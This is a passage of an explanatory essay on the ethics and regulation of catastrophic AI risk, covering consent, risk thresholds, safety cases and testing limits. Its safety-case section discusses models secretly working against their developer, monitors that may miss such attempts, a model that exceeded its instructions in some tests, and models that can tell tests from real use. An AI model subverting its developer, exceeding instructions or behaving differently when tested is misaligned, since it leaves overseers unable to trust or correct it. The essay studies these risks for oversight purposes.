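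The time available to respond may be the most serious constraint. The water agency could check its plan every five years, while an AI system might cause severe harm within hours. Mengesha treats short response times as a reason to agree on responses in advance, since institutions may not be able to learn from repeated failures. Preparation can prevent days of argument about who should act, but it cannot help if the first visible sign is the catastrophe itself. A developer that fears such a harm therefore has to put its strongest safeguards in place before release, or withhold the model.

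## Who may impose the risk, and on whom

A developer that builds a dangerous system endangers people who have never heard of it. Comparing the launch of superintelligence to surgery obscures this, because a patient agrees to an operation, but nobody has asked the eight billion people who might die in a failed launch.

Suppose a company expects its next system to add 20 years to everyone's life, with a 1% chance of killing everyone instead. For a person with 40 years left, launching would raise the expected remaining years from 40 to 59.4 (0.99 × 60). Philosophers disagree about whether that gain would make it permissible for the company to launch.

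### Adding up the harms

Anyone who adds up expected benefits and harms, without considering consent, would approve the launch unless an alternative such as waiting had a higher total. The 80 million expected deaths count against the launch, but the extra years of life far outweigh them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes two reasonable judgements that we must reject if we always choose the option with the fewest expected deaths. People may prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, because they especially want to avoid large disasters, even though the second option has half as many expected deaths. People may also think it fairer to expose 100 people to a 1% chance of death each than to expose one person to a 90% chance, even though the first option has 1 expected death and the second has 0.9.

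Like Bostrom's go/no-go test, adding up gains and losses across people also leaves out who benefits. If one person in ten would gain nothing from the company's system, someone in that group with 40 years left to live would lose about five months of life expectancy for other people's benefit.

### Rights against being put at risk

If people have a right not to be killed, they may also have a right that others not risk killing them. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of killing someone would still violate this right. If any chance did, nobody could drive through a town without the permission of everyone living there. The right must therefore permit some risks, but Nozick doubted that a probability limit could separate them from the rest. People who believe in strong rights think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so they have no obvious reason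 to ignore small probabilities. *Risk Ethics* adds that a limit set without considering the benefits is implausible, though regulators in some industries do set numerical limits.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, another philosopher of rights, doubted in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) that a right not to be harmed implies a general right not to be put at risk. If she is correct, the launch might violate people's rights only if it failed, and no one would survive that failure to seek redress.

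The company's launch is a clearer case than driving. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, a 1% chance of death equals about 14 years of ordinary risk. Someone who accepts a right against risk would forbid the launch unless everyone exposed had agreed to it or the benefits were large enough to override the right. There is no agreed account of how large the benefits must be.

### A fair exchange

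In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and then tries to say when others may override it. In his view, one driver may endanger another because the other may do the same to them. More generally, people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

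By this test, a large total benefit is not enough. The 20 extra years would have to reach both the company's customers and a farmer who never uses AI, and a company's promise is a weak guarantee of that. Reciprocity also creates a difficulty, because other companies could claim the same permission. If ten of them each launched separately with a 1% risk, the total risk would be nearly 10%.

### What each person could reject

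Contractualists ask whether an action follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare individual complaints instead of adding them up, so a million headaches cannot outweigh one death. They disagree about whether to judge the complaints before the outcome (ex ante) or after it (ex post).

Suppose a vaccine would spare a million children a month of illness each but kill one of them, and nobody can tell which. Before the outcome is known (ex ante), each child avoids a month of illness in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of death, which most parents would accept. Afterwards (ex post), one child is dead, and no other child has a complaint nearly as strong. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante approach. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* rejects it because it has implications that many contractualists would find very hard to accept. *The Luckless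 and the Doomed* defends the ex post approach but acknowledges that it seems to forbid many valuable activities.

The company's launch easily passes the ex ante test. At a 1% risk, a person with 40 years left needs about five extra months of life from a successful launch to offset the risk, and one with 70 years left needs about eight and a half. Ex post, the first person would lose 40 years from a failed launch and 20 from withholding it. Someone who compared those losses without weighting them by probability would forbid the launch. If success brought 1,400 years of life, the same comparison would favour launching, unless being killed is worse than missing a benefit.

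*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that a low probability of harm weakens a person's complaint only if the risk is objective, meaning that it comes from chance in the world and not from ignorance. This matters for AI because the company's 1% might mean only that it is 99% sure the system is safe, even though the system is in fact certain to be either safe or lethal. If it is lethal, the company's confidence would not weaken anyone's complaint under this proposal.

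| Approach | Everyone gains 20 years | One person in ten gains nothing | Condition for launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | Permits | Permits | No alternative has a higher total |
| Rights against risk | Forbids | Forbids | Everyone agrees, or the benefits override the right |
| Fair exchange | Permits with guarantees | Forbids | A fair system brings the benefits to each person |
| Ex ante contractualism | Permits | Permits, because the others' claims are stronger | No one's expected loss exceeds the largest expected gain |
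| Ex post contractualism | Forbids, unless low odds weaken complaints | Forbids, with the same exception | Failure would cost no one more than withholding would |

Extinction also removes a common justification for everyday risks, that society can compensate the victims, because nobody would be alive to pay or receive compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante approach cannot explain why victims deserve compensation at all.

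### What could count as consent

Unanimous consent would settle the matter under almost any of these views, but it is impossible to obtain. Requiring it would also give every person a veto over every risk, creating what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a society of stalemates. Philosophers have therefore asked what people would agree to if they did not know their place in society. John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected value, and Rawls thought they would choose maximin. With a 1% chance of extinction, Harsanyi's answer supports the launch and Rawls's reasoning would seem to oppose it, so what people would hypothetically consent to depends on the disputed choice of decision rule.

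People who buy a product do consent, but only to their own part of the transaction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally, 57% said it was bad for society, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction. People can therefore find a chatbot useful without approving of what its maker plans to build next, and subscribers can't consent on behalf of people who don't subscribe.

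Elections give governments authority to impose some risks on those who voted against them. But voters choose between parties on many issues at once, and in an AP-NORC poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 39% of American adults said neither major party could be trusted to handle AI well. An American election also gives no authority over people in other countries, who make up about 96% of those a failed launch would kill.

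The same AP-NORC poll surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. On the pace of AI development, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that also offered "not sure" as an answer, in which 63% said "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". The share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in both surveys, so it doesn't seem to come from people who had no opinion and felt obliged to pick an answer.

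Most voters favour caution on AI even when the question mentions competition with China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording may have raised that figure, since few people like to say they oppose care. An earlier poll also found a majority for caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% of 1,001 people preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up, in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution.

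Wanting AI to slow down is different from wanting it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States needed AI to compete and expected it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. In answering these questions, respondents did not weigh a stated benefit against a stated chance of extinction, so their answers cannot authorise the company's launch, but they make it hard for a developer to claim that the public has accepted the current pace.

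A treaty would come closest to consent on behalf of the world, although some governments would sign without asking their citizens. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes what heads of government would risk in deciding whether to sign a treaty halting work towards superintelligence. Wrongly refusing could lead to extinction, while wrongly signing could deprive their countries of medical, scientific and economic benefits and leave them behind any country that stayed out or cheated.

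### The odds that company leaders give

The people closest to making the decision often put the risk of catastrophe well above 1%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk have given interview estimates of about 10–25% for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Amodei gave a 1 in 4 chance in 2025 that AI's future goes "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction. For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

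Suppose the company's risk of killing everyone were 25% instead of 1%. The sum of everyone's expected gains and losses would still favour the launch, because average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 to 45 years. But everyone with more than 60 years left could expect to lose years of life. Most of those people are children, who cannot vote and have had no say.

Leaders who believe such odds can argue that they should continue because others would develop superintelligence without them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Musk has indicated he takes part for this reason. If the belief is true, a careful company might lower the risk by continuing. But if several companies act on this argument, together they create the risk that each calls inevitable. The argument also doesn't show that the public has consented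 to the risk.

### Five developers and one mistake

Even developers who cared only about the common good would release dangerous systems too often if each could act alone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, explain why. If each of N developers has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one releases it is

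1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to proceed, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty developers it is 88%. The most optimistic developer decides for everyone, just as the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win an auction. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this but had not, and the rabbits eventually destroyed large areas of farmland.

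The 41% figure assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. If they all relied on the same flawed test and always erred together, the chance of release would fall to 10%, but none of them could warn the others. Commercial pressure would probably make each developer more likely to err than an altruist would be.

One remedy is for the developers to share their evidence before deciding. This takes time, may reveal dangerous information, and may not settle their disagreement. Another is for each developer to demand stronger evidence, since that developer might be the most optimistic of the group. In one of the paper's examples, where a typical error in estimating the benefit is 1, a lone developer should act on any estimate above 0. Two developers should each require at least 0.54, and four should each require 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who adjust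 for the problem in this way largely avoid it. But a company has to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and it may lose business to a rival that doesn't adjust.

Developers could also hand the decision to the group or to a public body. The next table assumes that each of five developers also has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous.

| Who decides | Chance of releasing a dangerous system | Chance of withholding a safe one |
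|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen developer decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree to release | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting counters the unilateralist's curse remarkably well, but it needs everyone to obey the result and loses much of its advantage if the voters all overlook the same thing. Requiring unanimity reverses the curse, since the most pessimistic developer then decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that treaties have this problem when every signatory must ratify them. A treaty to restrain AI could fail because one government underestimated the danger.

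*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without the group's approval has usually been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a good reason not to require group approval for every invention, but a weaker reason to exempt launches that could kill everyone, because past successes come from a world in which people survived the mistakes.

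### People who never agreed to wait

Withholding AI also harms people without their consent. If a company or government delays a system that would have cured a patient's cancer, and she dies before its release, she has died because of a decision she had no part in. Her claim against the delay does not depend on counting future generations or assuming that people could live for 1,400 years.

About 170,000 people die each day, so in about 15 months as many people die as the company's launch would kill in expectation. If the launch would have prevented all those deaths, a longer delay would cause more deaths among people now alive than it prevented, even if it removed the whole 1% risk. If the launch would have prevented a tenth of them, the break-even delay would be almost 13 years.

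Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. This distinction helps justify a company's decision not to build an AI system that might have led to a cure, since the company usually has no duty to invent one. It gives less support to a government that forbids a willing company to treat a willing patient, because the government is interfering with both of them. The government then owes the patient a justification, just as the company owes one to the people it endangers.

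Imposing a delay still differs from imposing the risk, because most people who wait would survive to receive the benefits later and could vote to end the delay. But people who die during the delay would never receive those benefits, so the conflict between old and young over timing is also a conflict over consent.

Hansson's test of fair exchange can apply to a delay as well as a launch. A government that held back a general release could let hospitals use the model under supervision, and could fund medical research that did not depend on it. Patients would then receive something in return for waiting, though these measures would come too late for some.

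## Setting a limit on residual risk and showing that a system meets it

Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and airliners endanger people who have never individually agreed to the risk. Regulators therefore limit the residual risk and require operators to show that their systems stay within it. Frontier AI has no agreed limit, though researchers, developers and the European Commission have proposed ways to set one, often borrowing from older industries.

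### Limits in British law, nuclear power and aviation

British employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the idea in 1949, in a case about a miner who died when an underground roadway collapsed. An employer may omit a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, combines this duty with bands of risk:

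| Yearly chance of death for one person | Band | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable | Keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Maintain the existing precautions; usually nothing more |

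Suppose a chemical plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death each year, which is in the tolerable band. Over 20 years, that means 0.4 expected deaths. A new safety valve would halve the risk, preventing 0.2 expected deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve's benefit is worth £400,000. If costs become grossly disproportionate at three times the benefit, the plant must install the valve at any price up to £1.2 million, even though its risk is already below the upper limit.

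In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals relative to the risks people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of fatal cancer. Americans then had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal limits the added risk to 5 in 10 million a year. That risk is too small to observe directly, so engineers use an intermediate target of no more than one core-damaging accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation.

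Experience provides a rough check on that target. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five melted down in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American target, although four of the five reactors were outside the United States and their designs varied greatly.

Aviation regulators require that any failure that would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. This limit applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators derived it from the record of older airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or about one per 10 million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft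 might have 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure and divided that rate among them. They also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

None of these limits transfers easily to extinction. If an AI system had a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone each year, each person's risk would be at the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable band, but the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. HSE is stricter about large accidents, and regards one that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If that limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing 8 billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. Which number to borrow from another industry therefore depends on whether the aim is to limit the risk to each person or the risk of many people dying at once.

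### The evidence behind the numbers

According to Carpenter and colleagues, regulators in established fields can use probabilities because people know which harms to look for and have tested models of how often those harms occur and how severe they are. A new drug might damage the liver, for example, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and can count the cases in a trial. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared definitions and reporting systems that make such counts possible.

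Aviation engineers can also estimate an aircraft's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose either of two independent flight computers can control the aircraft, and each fails on average once in 100,000 flight hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, but tests only have to show that each computer meets the 1 in 100,000 rate. Engineers have no similar way to divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates.

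Aviation regulators require stricter development and checking for software whose failure would have worse effects, rather than relying on a measured failure rate. This approach is a closer precedent for AI than the one-in-a-billion figure. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can depend on an assumption. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to readings from a single faulty sensor. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct such a problem within seconds.

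### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

A risk threshold limits the probability and size of a harm, while a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must have specified safeguards in place. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed that companies had defined only capability thresholds. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply reliably. They recommended first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using that to set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions.

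Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that criminals use a model to carry out an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that ten groups will try each year and that each has a 1% chance of getting past the model's safeguards. If s is the chance that a group with the model's full help succeeds, the yearly risk is about 10 × 0.01 × s, so s must be at most 0.1% to stay within the limit. The developer can then design tests to check whether the model would give such a group a higher chance of success than that.

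The capability threshold is a convenient stand-in for the risk people care about, because a developer can test its own model but cannot easily count the criminals who might misuse it. But the threshold depends on the other estimates. If 100 groups try instead of ten, the acceptable value of s falls to 0.01%, even though the model has not changed. A better way around the safeguards would also lower it. If a developer never publishes the estimates behind its threshold, outsiders cannot tell when the threshold is out of date.

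OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds but no numerical limit on risk. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. People who agree about a model's capabilities could therefore still disagree about whether its safeguards are sufficient.

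### Risk tiers and the European rule

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss risk tiers, which are bands of expected harm with a planned response for each. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) gives an example in which an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm is acceptable but a 95% chance is not. For a serious harm, a 1% chance is acceptable but a 5% chance is not.

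They recommend numerical estimates wherever the evidence allows. Cybersecurity is a good candidate because organisations already report attacks, and small AI-assisted attacks on weak systems will probably come before large ones on well-defended systems. Where numbers would be too uncertain, they would define the tiers by scenarios, with a complete disaster as the top tier and partial versions of it as the lower tiers. They would use capability tests alone only if scenarios did not work either, because such tests can miss uneven abilities and show only the least that a model can do.

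Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers that grow with the measurement error and the severity of the harm. If the limit is 1% and the estimate could be too low by a factor of three, a developer should treat any estimate above about 0.33% as over the limit. Developers would classify a model before training, periodically during training, before release, and again if the threat changed. They could then choose the cheapest mix of safeguards that brought the risk down, or regulators could require particular ones, such as protection against theft of the weights, whatever the cost. If attackers can still remove the safeguards from an extremely capable model, the developer should not deploy it.

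Jones and Bostrom calculated how much risk the expected benefits could justify. Caputo and colleagues think that benefits should eventually count in risk tiers, but would leave them out until people can measure them well enough to compare. Leaving them out prevents a developer from using speculative benefits to justify a real danger, but it also holds a model that could save many lives to the same limit as one that writes advertisements.

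The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a similar structure. It is a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) sets out its rules for the most advanced models. A company that signs must state and justify its criteria for accepting systemic risk, including any risk tiers. It must assess each model against these criteria at least before putting it on the EU market. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It also commits to deciding, based on the result, whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model.

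The company chooses the criteria but must justify them to the Commission's AI Office. Two signatories could therefore accept different levels of risk from almost identical models. The Code's drafters expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so officials could compare their criteria closely. Caputo and colleagues would instead have governments and public deliberation settle how much risk is acceptable, because companies under competitive pressure have a reason to choose lenient limits.

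### The risk a model adds

Developers often measure marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk without it. The baseline includes whatever people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other AI models. Carpenter and colleagues cite a RAND study (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) in which researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Groups with access to a language model produced plans little more viable than those of the other groups. The study tested only models available at the time, so it cannot show how much later models would add to the risk.

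The comparison keeps a developer from being blamed for dangers its model does not affect. But the choice of baseline can make almost any model look harmless. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% without AI and 2% if one or both of two equally capable models are available. Once one is on the market, releasing the other adds no risk. If each company includes the other's model in its baseline, both can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though their models together have doubled the chance of an attack.

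Small increases in risk can also accumulate, just as they can when regulators limit each release separately. If each developer counts the earlier models as part of its baseline, none of them reports the total. A limit on the total risk from all models would avoid this, but someone would have to divide it among companies.

OpenAI's framework uses marginal reasoning in two places. Among other criteria, a danger must be "net new" before the company tracks it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided this does not raise the overall level of risk. That condition is sensible but hard to verify, and OpenAI would judge whether it is met even though it benefits from relaxing its rules.

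### What goes into a safety case

Once a limit exists, someone has to show that the system meets it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries, where operators use them to argue that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. British regulators began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain their decisions to build or deploy a system.

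A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is assessing four claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the claims, and the left column below paraphrases them. The other columns give examples of what a safety case might contain.

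| Claim | Possible evidence | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data and records | Reviewers find tasks that rewarded it |
| Demanding tests do not bring out subversion | Results from several stages of training | The tests differ too much from real work |
| Models have not attempted it during internal use | Activity logs and monitors' alerts | The logs cover only part of the work |
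| People could detect the reasoning behind it | Trials of the monitoring system | Monitors miss known examples |

The argument is that a model with no incentive to subvert its developer, no sign of doing so under pressure and no history of it is unlikely to start. Much of this depends on how reliably monitors detect attempts. If monitors catch 90% of attempts, they would almost certainly have caught at least one of 20 independent attempts. If they catch only 10%, there is a 12% chance that they would have missed all 20. Setting out the case this way shows reviewers that better monitors would also strengthen the evidence about internal use.

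A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, since it had flown for decades.

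### Safety cases before training continues

Most safety cases support a decision to put something into use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI said these documents should ideally be safety cases, but it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

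*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜淑情 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the detailed rules. The safety case must cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the developer contains the model and monitors its actions. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the training team must answer it. The chief scientist and the senior leaders responsible for research and safety then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The developer must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery undermines the case.

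Individual vetoes help most when the reviewers judge independently. These reviewers would work for the same company and read the same document, so they would often miss the same flaws.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover deploying a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it resumed frontier training, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates to 1 October. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to external release.

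Outsiders can check only part of this work. OpenAI has given Apollo and three other organisations access to some of its internal tools, models and records, and says their assessments will complement its safety cases. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Wider access matters because an assessor who sees only the evidence in a safety case is unlikely to find what the developer left out.

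OpenAI has since proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a perplexity limit. OpenAI has left open who would enforce the limits.

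### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

People who wrote a safety case used to learn a lot about the system by writing it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026 by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, warns that this can no longer be assumed, because developers are under pressure to move quickly and AI tools can produce a coherent document that nobody involved really understands. The paper therefore makes the decision-maker's understanding a separate part of the decision.

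The decision-maker writes a statement claiming to understand four things well enough: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering. They should be able to explain the reasoning behind each, predict what would happen if an important fact changed, challenge the argument and say how it could be revised. They don't have to master every detail. A director, for example, may rely on an engineer's judgement, but must say so and give a reason for trusting it.

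The most useful part is a list of what the decision-maker does not understand, with a note on whether the decision depends on each item. It would be fine for a board member in the opening case to trust the result of a statistical test without knowing how the test works. But her decision could easily depend on why the model went beyond its instructions in four of its 100 tests. If she did not know why, she would have to find out, justify relying on someone who knew, or decline to approve the release.

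Barrett and colleagues also tell reviewers to look for cases that seem convincing only because someone has left out awkward facts or dissenting experts. This advice would have been useful in reviewing the Nimrod safety case. They tried the method on two scenarios, including one in which a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write its code, and found that it improved both the system's design and the argument. But they have not tested it with real decision-makers, so it is unclear whether the statements would reveal ignorance or just produce another well-written document.

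### How much testing can prove

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials with no failures, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Time at 2,500 trials a week |
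|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 12 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 23 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 23,000 years |

A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 47,000 trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The board's model failed four times in 100, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 9%.

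Automated testing can run far more than 2,500 tests a week, but the calculation still requires independent trials that resemble real use, and a substantially changed model needs new trials. The evidence is weaker still if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

A developer could test several safeguards separately, as aviation engineers do. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would all fail together once in a billion, and showing this takes about 9,000 trials if they are tested separately, instead of 3 billion if they are tested together. But a shared weakness would remove most of that protection, and there is little evidence that safeguards are independent when they all depend on the same model.

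### When the argument itself may be wrong

A safety case can claim a risk far lower than any test could show, because it may rest on theory as well as trials. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that the theory, the model or the calculation might be wrong. Suppose a case puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The overall risk is

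0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000.

This is about a thousand times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Lowering the claimed figure to one in a trillion would make almost no difference, while halving the chance of a flaw would halve the overall risk. A second, independent argument of equal strength would lower the risk to about two in a billion, because a flaw in one argument would matter only if the other were also flawed.

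Such flaws do occur in expert work. The designers of the hydrogen bomb used in the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 expected a yield of about 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to it.

For frontier AI, both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one may be much higher. Suppose the board receives a safety case that has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that the risk if it is flawed is one in twenty, the pessimistic team's estimate. Even if there were no risk when the case is sound, the overall risk would be 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

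### Should regulators keep numerical limits?

Critics can reasonably ask what purpose a limit of 1 in 10,000 serves if nobody can show that a model meets it. Developers could adjust their assumptions until the estimated risk fell just below the limit, and a precise figure might make people think that somebody had measured the risk. Some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, may be impossible to quantify. A limit can also distract from how well an organisation works. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* describes an essay by David Robinson, who wrote those safety reports. He wants AI companies to have backup systems like those of nuclear plants and airports, but blames the companies' culture more than any missing rule.

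The history of nuclear power supports both sides. In 1975 a large American study calculated that reactor accidents were extremely unlikely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, after reviewers found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. Small leaks and human error both contributed to it, and the study had correctly identified both as major dangers. Its comparison of the dangers was therefore valuable even though its totals were unreliable. The Commission adopted its numerical goals in 1986.

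A limit also requires people to state how much risk they are accepting. A company with only a capability threshold still accepts some probability of disaster, but outsiders cannot compare that probability with another company's or add the two together. Rough estimates are enough to judge whether a system meets the limit if they all fall on the same side of it, as in break-even analysis.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 falls between the board's estimates of 1 in a million and 1 in 20, so the board would also need a rule about which estimate to use. If the developer could choose the optimistic estimate, the limit would restrain almost nobody. If it had to satisfy the more pessimistic team, the limit would work as a ban until the evidence improved. Critics would say this amounts to a halt, while supporters could answer that a nuclear operator who could not rule out a 5% chance of disaster would not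 receive a licence either.

Numerical limits are most useful for harms that people can count, such as fraud and smaller cyberattacks, because they can use each year's incidents to correct their estimates. For loss of control and extinction, regulators could still set a limit and reject models that clearly exceed it, but they should not approve a model just because someone has produced an estimate below the limit. They would also need to consider how the developer contains the model, whether outsiders can check the developer's claims, and whether the developer can reverse the step it wants to take.

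## Company promises to stop when a threshold is reached

A limit on risk protects people only if a developer acts when its model exceeds the limit. Since 2023, leading AI companies have published policies that state what they will do if that happens. The policies consist largely of conditional commitments, which are promises to take a stated step, such as stopping, if a stated condition is met.

### Agreeing on a promise without agreeing on the odds

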